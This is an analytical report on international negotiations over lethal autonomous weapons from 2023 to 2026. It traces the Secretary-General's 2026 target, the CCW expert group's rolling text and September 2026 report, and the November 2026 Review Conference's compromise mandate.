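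By August 2026 the group had grown to more than 70 states, 66 of them CCW parties, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). The campaign counted 130 countries in favour of a legally binding instrument in general, so many governments that wanted a treaty had not said they would negotiate one from this draft.

The 66 states that had declared themselves ready to negotiate from a text make up just over half of the CCW's 128 parties. The campaign pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a state propose a new protocol in writing. The Secretary-General must then ask all parties for their views, and if a majority agrees, a negotiating conference open to every state follows. But the 66 had not agreed to call a conference over the objections of Russia and the United States, so it is not clear that a majority supported this route.

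### What the date changed

Even without Guterres, governments' actions would have made 2026 a year of decision. The CCW's five-yearly Review Conference was due, and the parties had timed the GGE's earlier work to end at the previous conference. SIPRI (2025) called the end of 2026 "a critical juncture" because the GGE's mandate would expire and the Review Conference would meet, alongside developments in the General Assembly and in smaller groups of states.

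Finishing by the end of 2025, as governments preferred, would have left a year for negotiations before Guterres's 2026 deadline. Some of the governments that agreed to this wording may have had his timetable in mind. They may also have been impatient after a decade of talks. The calendar does not explain the preference, and the 2023 final report does not mention Guterres's target.

The 2026 target may also have contributed to the General Assembly's involvement. Stop Killer Robots (2023) presented the first resolution and the joint appeal as signs of growing attention to the subject. But it also traced the resolution to a joint statement that 70 states made at the First Committee in 2022, before anyone had proposed the 2026 target.

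The decisions that set a timetable followed the CCW's schedule, and the 2026 target does not appear to have driven governments' actions. In 2024 and 2025, when the CCW schedule required little of them, governments could have pursued the target by opening negotiations in New York or outside the UN, as Human Rights Watch urged. Instead, they held two days of consultations, designed not to pre-empt the CCW talks in Geneva, and a 31-minute annual meeting.

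Supporters of the date can fairly reply that it was never going to bind anyone and was meant to concentrate attention. Stop Killer Robots wrote in September 2024 that it was "essential to meet this deadline". A date also let campaigners show that a procedure was too slow, which is harder to do without a deadline. The number of states ready to negotiate from the draft rose by more than half in the last year before the Review Conference, as one would expect if the deadline worked. But the expiry of the GGE's mandate would have had much the same effect. Robert in den Bosch, the group's chair, credited the mandate in a speech to delegates in New York, published by the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands. He said its three-year length "allows us to concentrate our efforts".

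The case against the target is that it was easy to set and missing it had no consequences. Guterres and Spoljaric had no negotiating days or votes to offer and could not penalise delay. Russia and the United States did not have to argue against the date, because no resolution contained it. They could continue to maintain that existing law was enough, a position Reuters (2026) reported that August.

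Guterres and Spoljaric quietly dropped their 2026 deadline. *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’* (Global Issues, May 2025) reported that Guterres still wanted prohibitions and regulations by 2026. When he and Spoljaric renewed their appeal in August 2026, in a text published by the ICRC, they mentioned their call of three years earlier but not its deadline. "Negotiations must begin now", they wrote, but they set no date for concluding them. Stop Killer Robots had also changed its goal for 2026 to launching negotiations. It thought one year was enough to complete them, so its timetable put a treaty in 2027 at the earliest.

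The target probably helped campaigners press their case more than it changed any government's policy. It also set a standard that almost no realistic result would meet. In a video message in November, Guterres asked the Review Conference to move towards negotiating a binding instrument. The states there agreed on two years of drafting, which went further than any earlier CCW mandate on autonomous weapons. Deen (2026) covered the message under the headline *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, which treated the whole effort as a failure.

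## The rolling text and the September 2026 report

The 2026 target passed without a treaty, but the GGE finished its report that September after three years of work on the chair's rolling text. The report characterizes lethal autonomous weapon systems, restricts their use and requires human involvement, all in much more detail than the eleven guiding principles. But in the last week of talks the United States and Russia had several of the stronger provisions removed, and governments afterwards gave very different accounts of what they had achieved.

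### A draft that committed nobody

The chair, Robert in den Bosch, put forward the first rolling text during the group's second session of 2024. He later told a preparatory committee, in a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that he had compiled it from states' proposals at the first session and the group's earlier work. He revised it after each round of talks, so delegates could debate its wording instead of repeating their general positions.

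Governments that opposed a treaty could take part in the drafting because the mandate left the nature of the instrument open. In the final week, France and Portugal both reminded the other delegations that they were not writing a treaty. Portugal concluded that this gave delegations "added room for flexibility", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the meeting on 3 September.

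The chair divided the text into five boxes. The first described the weapons, the second listed general rules of humanitarian law, and the third contained the prohibitions and the provisions on human control. The fourth covered precautions over a weapon's life cycle, and the fifth covered accountability. Delegates worked through them box by box. At the March 2026 session, they read the whole draft in three days, received new versions of the first three boxes on Wednesday night, and spent the rest of the week on the first and third (Varella, 2026, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*).

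Agreement on any box was provisional. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opens with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". Negotiators often use this rule because it lets a government accept a sentence in one box without giving up its leverage over another. But it also lets a government object on the last night of negotiations to a sentence that everyone has accepted for a year.

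The rolling text had four main versions before the final session, dated November 2024, May 2025, December 2025 and June 2026. The June version dropped the boxes, and on 7 July the chair inserted it into a draft of the group's report. He circulated further suggestions in August and held three more rounds of informal consultations on them. When the final session opened on 31 August, he told delegates that they had the room for only thirty more hours, according to a United Nations transcript.

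### Three provisions from draft to report

The group's description of an autonomous weapon changed in almost every version of the text. The group calls this description a characterization to avoid the legal weight of a definition. In the November 2024 version, an autonomous weapon was an "integrated combination" of weapons and technology. In May 2025 the chair removed "identify" from the list of things the machine does by itself, leaving "select" and "engage". He restored it in December.

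The dispute over this verb affected which weapons the text would cover. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, explains why in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). Armed forces identify and select targets in many stages, and people always carry out some of them. Before launch, for example, they choose the category of target, build the profile that the weapon will look for and decide how close a match it needs. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it identifies, selects and engages a target on its own, a government can point to a minor human contribution to one of the three and argue that the weapon falls outside the text. Sari recommended going back to two verbs, with selection understood to include identification, but the group kept all three.

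The December 2025 draft had four paragraphs of prohibitions. The first three barred states from using an autonomous weapon that was inherently indiscriminate or otherwise incapable of complying with humanitarian law, from directing one at civilians, and from using one if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. Under the fourth, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that could not comply. Most of this was existing law, but the paragraph on effects applied it to software whose behaviour its user cannot foresee.

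The same draft said that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use of these weapons lawful, and listed five measures that states should take. Commanders would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The system could not significantly change its own mission parameters, could be deactivated in time, and would operate within a defined perimeter. There would be a responsible chain of command, in which a human assessed the legal obligations and gave "due regard" to ethical considerations.

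At the March 2026 session, the United States proposed replacing wording that included the central phrase, "human control", with "good faith human judgement and care". Many delegations rejected this as too weak.

| Subject | December 2025 | June and July 2026 | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the weapon | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | "components operating together" |
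| What it does without a human | "identify, select, and engage a target" | The same three verbs | The same three verbs, plus "in a way that results in loss of life" |
| Unforeseeable effects | No use if effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" | The ban remains | Weaker language, according to Brazil |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if the weapon cannot comply with humanitarian law | The paragraph remains | No such paragraph |
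| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Judgement and control at a level that suits the context and the system | "control and human judgment" |
| Reliability | No explicit requirement | Critical functions must be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | No such requirement |

Brazil, Türkiye and the United States disagree about nearly everything else in the report, but all three used the phrase "control and human judgment" when describing it. In December the wording was "human judgement and control", where "human" plausibly applies to both nouns, but in the new order it applies only to "judgment". Italy said that, under the report, humans exercise this judgement and control "directly or indirectly". A commander who sets a weapon's limits in advance and then has no further contact with it could claim to be exercising control indirectly.

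### What paragraph 25 covers

Sari's second analysis, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), examines the characterization that the group finally adopted as paragraph 25. Under that paragraph, such a system consists of at least one weapon and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target with loss of life as the result, and of doing so without a human operator intervening.

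Sari calls the adoption of the report a significant diplomatic breakthrough but the formula only a mixed success. The first difficulty is the phrase "operating together". Under the earlier wording, "functionally integrated", a component was part of the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. Under that wording, the station was not part of the weapon system, because the battery can fire without the data. But the two do operate together, at least in the ordinary sense of the words.

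The chair told delegates that the new phrase "ultimately conveys the same meaning" and merely avoids a term that they understood in different ways. Sari doubts this. Engineers build a launcher to fit a missile, and the two stay together, but modern forces increasingly connect many sensors, computers and weapons in a network and vary the combination. On Monday, a ground radar might detect a tank, a computer at headquarters confirm it and a drone attack it. On Tuesday, a satellite might detect the target and a different drone attack it. It may therefore be impossible to determine in advance which combination is the autonomous weapon.

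The words "capable of" widen the scope further. Sari argues that, read literally, they could cover individual sensors and computers simply because these might contribute to an autonomous weapon's attack. States that must review new weapons under Additional Protocol I might then have to review equipment that nobody regards as a weapon. Sari does not think this is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether anyone intended it.

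In den Bosch tried to settle some of these questions on the last evening. Before the group adopted the paragraph, he read out the understandings on which it had proceeded, which a United Nations transcript records. Under these understandings, the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, including the loss of life. A weapon's intended purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals in those terms but not adopted them.

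This matters for weapons such as the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area, searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library and dives on a match. If the characterization depended on purpose, the Harpy's owner could say that it isn't a lethal weapon because it is meant to destroy radars. Under the chair's reading, it presumably counts as a lethal autonomous weapon because it can kill the people operating the radar.

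He also explained an exception for attacks on a "specific group of targets". If officers send a weapon against a particular enemy formation they have picked out, they have chosen the targets themselves, and the weapon is not autonomous under paragraph 25. If they instruct it to attack any tank it finds in a valley, they have chosen only a category of target. The weapon then selects which tanks to hit, so it falls within the characterization.

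No delegation objected when the chair asked for comments. But his understandings are a statement on the record, not part of the paragraph, so a government that dislikes his reading can still argue from the text alone. Colombia evidently saw this, because a week later it asked that future work be based on the report "including the interpretative declarations" he had made.

A broad characterization helps supporters of regulation because few weapons fall outside it. But it also covers more of the equipment used by a military that depends on networks of sensors, which gives that military more reason to demand weak rules.

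### The last day and a half

On the morning of Thursday 3 September, the chair circulated a revised draft of the report, from which he had deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer. He explained that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had. He suggested that states might return to the subject in later negotiations on an instrument. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia would also have liked a reference to the risk of irresponsible transfers.

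The first reactions were nevertheless warm. South Korea thought the group had "reached our destination", and Canada could accept the text as it stood. Switzerland called it "a minimum substantive basis" and warned that further deletions could endanger the whole package. Brazil said more dilution would be "untenable". Even the United States thought the draft reflected the need for both prohibitions and regulation and was robust enough to take the discussion forward. It still wanted to work on how the text stated the law, and called this work "a technical exercise". Russia considered the text a step in the right direction but thought some points still needed refining.

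By Friday the mood had changed. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, cited diplomatic sources who said that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions to a text that most other countries supported. A senior diplomat said that the United States had hardened its position over the previous six months and now favoured something closer to guidelines. The United States had formally asked at least six governments to back its position, which one of the diplomats took as a sign that it was at least trying to reach consensus.

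The most detailed account of what followed comes from the Washington Post, which relied on three people familiar with the talks and on documents it had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). As Yu (2026) summarises the account in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, American and Russian diplomats revised the text intensively in the last fifteen hours, in a closed meeting with the cameras off and without civil society observers. Each country had about ten legal experts, nearly twice as many people as other delegations, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the rewriting. The sources are anonymous, and neither government responded to the newspaper, but Austria made a similar complaint in public, telling the preparatory committee that "a few delegations" had brought in fundamental changes at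 the last minute.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final version has no references to the design and development of the weapons or to ethical considerations. The final version covers only humanitarian law, while the draft covered all international law. It also no longer requires predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

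The last of these deletions was probably the most damaging. Once an autonomous weapon is in the air, its operator cannot check each target. In Sari's analysis of the June draft, people can decide beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets and store their signatures, but only the weapon can confirm that a particular object is one of those radars. The law requires an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, so part of that duty falls to the machine. Sari read the requirement of predictability and traceability as the condition for delegating it. An operator had to be able to anticipate how the weapon would perform the task and account afterwards for how it did. Without that requirement, the text lets each military decide how dependable the weapon must be.

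The report keeps some of the idea. In den Bosch told the preparatory committee that the report still requires that people can understand the use of these weapons and their anticipated effects in different circumstances. But an army can understand that a weapon often misidentifies trucks as tanks and decide to use it anyway.

The deleted terms were in the June 2026 version of the rolling text but not in the December 2025 draft, although that draft does require that commanders can adequately anticipate and control a weapon's effects. Brazil's complaint that the terms had been in all the previous versions is therefore not quite right. The United States and Russia removed a provision that many delegations considered essential, but they did not undo three years of agreement on it.

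The Washington Post also reported the removal of a rule requiring human review before an attack on targets that AI had selected. Neither the December draft nor Sari's account of the June draft mentions a review of every target, and such a rule would have been odd in a text about weapons that select targets without human intervention. The report may refer to the clause on "assessment of legal obligations by a human". Sari thought the clause could mean either that a person had to answer for the legal assessment or that a person had to make it personally. He thought the second reading would in effect outlaw every autonomous weapon. A military power therefore had a reason to want the clause removed even if it did not object to human responsibility.

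The United States may also have been reluctant to accept international rules while it was rewriting its own. The Pentagon's 2023 guidelines on autonomous weapons require human judgement in reviewing these weapons, and the newspaper found the guidelines similar to the deleted clauses. But in June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its policy within ninety days, and the new version had not appeared by late September.

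Switzerland and Brazil called further cuts unacceptable on Thursday but accepted them a day later, because without a report they would have gone to the Review Conference in November with nothing to build on. The United States and Russia considered existing law sufficient, so they had less to lose if the talks failed and could demand more in exchange for their consent.

On Friday evening the chair suspended the meeting and asked the group to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that treats a decision made after midnight as if it were made the day before. The official date of adoption is therefore 4 September, while Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

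### Türkiye's reading of "must"

Just before that suspension, Türkiye put a statement on the record that illustrates how little a reluctant government thought it was accepting. The near-final text used the word "must" in at least six paragraphs. Türkiye said the word reflects only existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state's own obligations go. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, and it also would not accept that the six paragraphs reflect customary law, which binds states regardless of which treaties they have signed.

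The effect is clearest in the paragraph on legal reviews. Under the December 2025 draft, all states "should" review new autonomous weapons "in addition to their legal obligations". The September text uses "must", which looks stronger. But if, as Türkiye reads it, the duty extends only as far as a state's existing obligations, a state outside Additional Protocol I can conclude that the paragraph does not require it to conduct reviews, and the change may have weakened the rule.

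Türkiye limited other provisions in the same way in its statement. It said that "control and human judgment" created no standard beyond humanitarian law and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also said that the report could not be read as requiring companies or governments to share source code or training data. It repeated its view that the group's work should be neither a step towards a binding instrument nor the basis for one.

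Other governments did not have to accept this interpretation, but the report's own qualifiers make it hard to refute. The characterization is without prejudice to future understandings. The group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements without prejudging the nature of the instrument and "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", a phrase also used in the 2019 principles. Türkiye described these qualifiers as essential to its consent, so treaty supporters could not have removed them without losing the consensus.

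### What the ICRC had asked for

Shortly before the final session, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) judged that the July draft was already a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. It asked states to keep the characterization, the prohibitions, the detailed measures on human control and the requirements for testing and predictability, and it also proposed additions.

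States kept the characterization but loosened the wording about its components. The other three fared worse. States dropped the paragraph on manufacture and transfer from the prohibitions, and Brazil thought the adopted report no longer properly recognised the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. Panama regretted the lack of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France and the United States agreed that the group had not settled when states should review a weapon again after modifying it, which is a serious gap for systems whose software changes often.

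The ICRC's main addition would have been a ban on developing and using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or that search for people as targets. Part of the case for the ban is that people are hard to judge from sensor data. A tank usually remains a lawful target, but a soldier who is wounded or surrendering does not, and a machine may not detect the change. The ICRC found it hard to picture a realistic battle in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk of violating the law. It also expected them to spread to armed groups, criminals and police forces, which human rights law permits to use force only when absolutely necessary.

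A second proposal would have restricted all other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, warships and military radars. Many other objects are lawful targets only temporarily. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers in the morning and ordinary passengers in the afternoon. A weapon instructed in the morning might destroy the bus in the afternoon.

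The ICRC pointed out that the chair's earlier drafts had contained such a limit. The December 2025 version restricted use to "military objects" but omitted the words "by nature", so it would still have allowed an attack on the bus while it was carrying soldiers. By July the text no longer included even this weaker restriction.

Neither proposal had much chance in 2026. The United States and Russia were removing even clauses that elaborated on existing law, and a ban on targeting people would have created new law. It would also have affected weapons that many armies may want, especially small drones that hunt for infantry. The ICRC seems to have known this, as it called the two provisions critical for "any future legally binding instrument" and urged states to begin negotiations on the draft anyway. But negotiators who started from the adopted text would have to reintroduce the most protective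 rule over the objections of the governments that had just cut milder ones.

### Breakthrough or hollow text?

In den Bosch called the report "a monumental result". Germany praised it as a consensus on substance "so rarely seen in Geneva these days". The United States was especially pleased with the paragraphs on the human element and with the characterization, which it said had long eluded the group. India thought the elements "build upon and concretize" the eleven guiding principles, which it wanted the group to keep using.

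The characterization is the strongest evidence for this view. In 2019 a government could endorse every principle and still maintain that none of its weapons was autonomous. That is harder now, especially for a government that accepts the chair's understanding that whether a weapon counts as autonomous depends on its capabilities rather than its purpose. Russia, which had earlier wanted to discuss only future systems, has now accepted a text under which a munition that armies already possess would probably qualify as autonomous.

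There was also progress on the human role. The United States had resisted the phrase "human control" in 2019 and again in March 2026, but it joined a consensus that control and human judgement are necessary to uphold the law. The agreed text lists measures to put them into practice, which Principle (c) did not. Some of this progress predates the rolling text. When he presented his revised draft, the chair noted that one of its paragraphs was essentially the language of the GGE's 2023 report with some clarification added.

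Critics compare the report with the drafts rather than the 2019 principles, and by that standard it is a retreat. Austria found it "quite below our expectations". Cuba listed the deletions on prohibitions, ethics and predictability and called the text weakened. Mexico had hoped for a clearer definition of human control and firmer rules on testing and bias. The 2019 principles had not contained these provisions either, but that was little comfort to those who had spent three years working on them.

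The deletions also make it less certain that most CCW members wanted to negotiate on the basis of this text. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted 76 supporters by 4 September, 70 of them parties to the convention. But those states had endorsed versions dated between May 2025 and the start of the final session, before the last round of cuts. Most of them probably still wanted to negotiate. Austria, Brazil, Cuba and Mexico criticised the final text but asked for negotiations anyway, and Human Rights Watch, which documented the deletions, still considered the text a sufficient foundation.

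Both sides have a point, because the report made more progress on what the weapons are than on what states may do with them. A shared description saves negotiators from having to begin by writing one, and it will be awkward for any of the 128 parties to disown. The rules of conduct are mostly existing law, qualified by each state's own obligations, and they omit the paragraph on manufacture and the ban on targeting people. Russia did not have to change its position to join the consensus. A week after the adoption, it welcomed the report but said in the same statement that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that states should decide for themselves what form human control takes.

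## The November 2026 Review Conference

The September report gave the parties to the CCW a text to build on, but the GGE's mandate was about to expire. The Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 under the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, had to decide what the GGE should do next. Most attending states wanted the group to negotiate a treaty.

### The rival mandates

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed the fastest timetable, with 25 days of negotiation in 2027 and a draft protocol ready for that year's annual meeting. The GGE had met for 30 days over the previous three years, so the plan would have fitted almost as many days into one. Løvold points out that the proposal contained no prohibitions of its own. Negotiators would have started from the elements agreed in September, with all the gaps that the United States and Russia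 had made in them.

Peru's plan was slower. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair one of the conference's main committees, released a draft mandate on 23 October. According to Løvold, it provided for fifteen days of negotiation in 2027, another fifteen in 2028, and a draft protocol by 2028. The thirty days were five more than the seven states wanted, but were spread over a period twice as long. Schialer and Thöni began closed consultations on the draft on 28 October.

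Both plans specified a protocol, which would be binding, and this mattered more to campaigners than the extra year. Stop Killer Robots preferred a one-year deadline, but it most harshly criticized a mandate without a protocol or a specified outcome, calling it "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

The United States wanted a five-year process, lasting until about the next Review Conference, towards a non-binding text. It largely favoured leaving each state to impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. Russia also preferred open-ended discussions to negotiations, and voluntary guidelines to a protocol. During the conference it cited a working paper it submitted in 2024, in which it argued, according to Jurist, that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns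 against states' defence interests. Israel also opposed a timetable for a binding instrument.

The large European powers were divided. On 22 October, France and Germany joined a group of 50 states, including Italy, Brazil and Mexico, that called for a strict negotiating mandate. In early September, France had still been reminding delegates that they were not writing a treaty. That was compatible with its October position, because the GGE's old mandate left the legal form open and France wanted the next one to settle it. But joining the call was a clear shift for a government that had once promoted a political declaration instead of a treaty. Britain, which had resisted binding rules in 2021 and 2024, did not join the group.

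### The dispute over observers

The conference faced a possible dispute over observers before it reached any of these proposals. Organisations and states that are not parties to the CCW can attend its meetings as observers, and by long practice they may speak. The European Union is an observer because it has not joined the convention itself, although its member states have. *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (Løvold, 2026) reported on the eve of the conference that diplomats expected Russia to object to observers speaking, and that the argument could delay the real work by a day or more.

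On Monday, Russia blocked adoption of the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Adopting an agenda is normally a formality, but it also requires consensus.

Russia had done much the same at earlier meetings. In November 2023, its objection to observers forced the parties to hold their whole annual meeting informally and negotiate the outcome behind closed doors. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes* called this unprecedented. It happened again a year later, when Russia agreed to confirm the rules of procedure only if the other parties restricted what observers could do (Varella 2024, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*).

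In 2026 the dispute kept the conference from completing its general review of the convention. The parties hold review conferences to examine how the CCW and its five protocols are working, including the rules on mines, incendiary weapons and unexploded munitions. Work on autonomous weapons still went ahead, and by Tuesday delegates were debating the mandate. Pakistan told them that this "one defining decision" would determine the convention's credibility.

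Lost time mainly hurts governments that want a negotiating mandate, because they need every hour of a five-day meeting to win over the reluctant ones. A government content with no mandate, or a weak one, loses little by spending the first day on procedure. Russia may also have had a sincere grievance against the EU, which has taken Ukraine's side in the war, and either motive would have led to the same behaviour.

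### Ninety-eight states

Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots published a count titled *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist more cautiously describes the same 98 states as "supporting or open to" negotiating one. The difference matters because a government that is only open to a treaty may drop the idea as soon as a major power objects. Several news reports after the conference simplified the claim further, to nearly 100 countries supporting binding rules.

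If all 98 states are parties to the CCW, they make up more than three-quarters of its membership.

Other counts from the same autumn differ from this one because they measured different things. In October, 163 countries had voted in New York for negotiations on "an instrument", which need not be binding. Campaigners listed 130 countries in favour of a treaty in general. Fifty had called for a strict mandate, and only about a dozen supported the one-year deadline at the conference, according to Løvold. Support shrank as the commitment became more specific. A clear majority backed Peru's two-year plan early in the week, and it would very probably have passed if the CCW took votes. It is much less certain that the one-year plan would have passed.

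### The last night

Delegates did the final drafting in a closed meeting, so outsiders depend on what participants told them afterwards. The fullest account is Løvold's, in a newsletter published by Lex International, a group that advocates for a treaty. His sympathies are obvious, but the successive wordings he quotes are specific, and his account of how the night ended agrees with the Guardian's.

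| Time | Wording on the table | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiations on a "draft protocol", due by 2028 | Peru's original plan |
| Thursday evening | "negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" | Every operative part of the plan is now in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" | The protocol would mainly "specify" and "codify" existing law |
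| Friday night | A "protocol" | The word "framework" goes |
| Later that night | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions, with the presumption of a protocol" | A protocol becomes the expected result instead of the required one |
| Later still | "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" | The presumption goes |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | The reference to binding content goes |
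| By 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | "Negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" go |

By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of Peru's plan were in square brackets, which diplomats put around wording that not everyone has accepted. Løvold attributes the brackets to the United States and Russia together. One proposed alternative, "consider and formulate", was the wording of the GGE's expiring mandate, so accepting it would have meant asking the group to repeat what it had just done.

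Delegates also argued about what a protocol would be for. By Thursday, they had produced a heavily qualified sentence under which it would mostly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and develop new rules only "where necessary". They were repeating, in the negotiations over the mandate, the old dispute about whether humanitarian law is sufficient. A group that may only codify existing law cannot easily adopt the ban the ICRC wants on weapons that target people, because the law does not yet contain one.

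Friday's "framework protocol" puzzled almost everyone, because the CCW is already a framework convention and nobody seemed to know what a second framework within it would do. The majority therefore hardly made a concession by dropping the word "framework", though Løvold counts it as one.

The concessions that followed were substantive. An instrument with "binding and non-binding provisions" could still have been a good treaty. The CCW's 2003 protocol on explosive remnants of war, for example, combines legal duties with an annex of voluntary best practices. In that version, the phrase "with the presumption of a protocol" protected the majority's aim. The group would have worked towards a protocol unless states decided otherwise, so opponents would have had to argue for a change. Once the presumption was removed, supporters had to argue for their preferred legal form from the beginning and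 secure consensus on it.

By two in the morning the majority had stopped insisting on a treaty. It had only the verb "negotiate" and a promise that the instrument would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. The second objection is surprising because the CCW's full title includes the words "Prohibitions or Restrictions". Within an hour and a half the verb and the promise were both gone, and the talks ended just before five, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian.

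Delegates said in the hallways that the head of the Russian delegation claimed to have no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This may have been true, but it is also a convenient thing to say at two in the morning, because other delegates can't persuade a diplomat who lacks the authority to agree.

The American role in these last hours is less clear. The United States opposed a treaty mandate throughout the week, and Løvold blames both countries in his headline. But the objections he reports from after two o'clock are all Russian, and the Guardian also attributed the collapse to Russia. Washington may have been willing to accept "negotiate" once the instrument no longer had to be binding. It may equally have seen no need to object while Russia was already blocking the text, since it could avoid the blame by staying quiet.

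Under the consensus rule, any one of the 98 states supporting a treaty could also have blocked the 3:30 text. None did, although Stop Killer Robots had urged states to reject a mandate of this kind. The GGE's old mandate was expiring, so a refusal would have ended the talks in Geneva, and the majority had no other forum ready. In October Belgium had warned that failure to adopt a treaty mandate "would significantly weaken stakeholders' confidence" in the CCW. Russia and the United States could ignore the warning because it came with no plan to negotiate elsewhere.

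### What the conference adopted

According to Jurist's summary, the draft final document gives the GGE a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop, by consensus, an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The group is also to recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The parties will decide on the form only when the drafting is complete.

The verb "elaborate", which has drawn much of the criticism, is not new. The 2021 mandate already used it, though only of "possible measures", and over five years the group's task has grown from measures to elements to a whole text. In practice, diplomats elaborating an instrument by consensus propose wording, object to it and trade clauses, just as they would when negotiating one. Russia fought over the word because "negotiate" implies a treaty, and a government that has agreed to negotiate finds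 it harder to claim later that it never accepted the idea of one.

The mandate's missing reference to prohibitions and restrictions may do more damage. A delegation that refused every prohibition would have contradicted a mandate that included the reference. As the mandate stands, a text containing only good practices and weapons reviews would fully satisfy it.

At the pace of its last mandate, ten days a year, the group would have twenty days by the end of 2028. The seven states wanted twenty-five days for 2027 alone. Peru proposed fifteen days a year, or thirty over the two years, which is the number the group needed to produce the September report. But a shortage of days is probably not the main obstacle. In September the text lost the most in the last day and a half, after three years of preparation, and extra sessions would not have changed what the United States and Russia were prepared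 to accept.

In October, Løvold predicted that the United States and Russia would demand three things: voluntary measures in place of binding law, a consensus rule that gave each of them a veto, and an extension with no firm completion date. They got the veto but not the open-ended extension. The mandate ends in 2028, though five years would have suited the United States better. The two governments prevented a commitment to a binding text but could not get the others to rule one out.

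A protocol would be difficult to achieve because each step requires consensus. The GGE would have to agree on a text, then agree to recommend a binding form, and the parties would have to accept the recommendation. Russia or the United States could stop the process at any step. If both allowed the protocol to be adopted in late 2028, it would enter into force six months after twenty states had consented to be bound by it. The blinding lasers protocol took almost three years from adoption to entry into force, and the protocol on explosive remnants of war took three, so a protocol on autonomous weapons might enter into force around 2031.

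The end date is also politically awkward for treaty supporters who hope for a friendlier American government. President Trump's term runs until January 2029, and the CCW usually holds its annual meeting in November, so they will probably face the decision on form before he leaves office.

### Progress or delay

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate "a significant step forward in the field of humanitarian disarmament" in a press release reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). The ministry said that the task was to draft an instrument to regulate the use of these weapons, and that the consensus rule had made an immediate treaty mandate impossible. Both points are accurate, although Switzerland presided over the conference and had an interest in presenting it as a success. No earlier CCW mandate on autonomous weapons had called for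 a complete instrument.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's high representative for disarmament, was a little more reserved. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), she spoke of a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, given that Guterres had hoped for a binding agreement in 2026. Tired negotiators told NPR in *Killer robots* (2026) that the deal was better than nothing and showed that the UN's disarmament process could still work. That is a low standard, but perhaps a fair one, since the week began without an agenda.

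The best argument for the compromise is that it rules nothing out. The instrument can still become a protocol, the major military powers remain in the talks, and the group has a deadline. If the majority had refused the compromise, it would have had none of these in Geneva.

The ICRC, which usually avoids criticising governments in public, regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, and renewed its call for such rules the same day (ICRC, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, accused states of "pushing the can down the road for two more years". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, complained that states had settled for talking while the weapons "enable atrocities".

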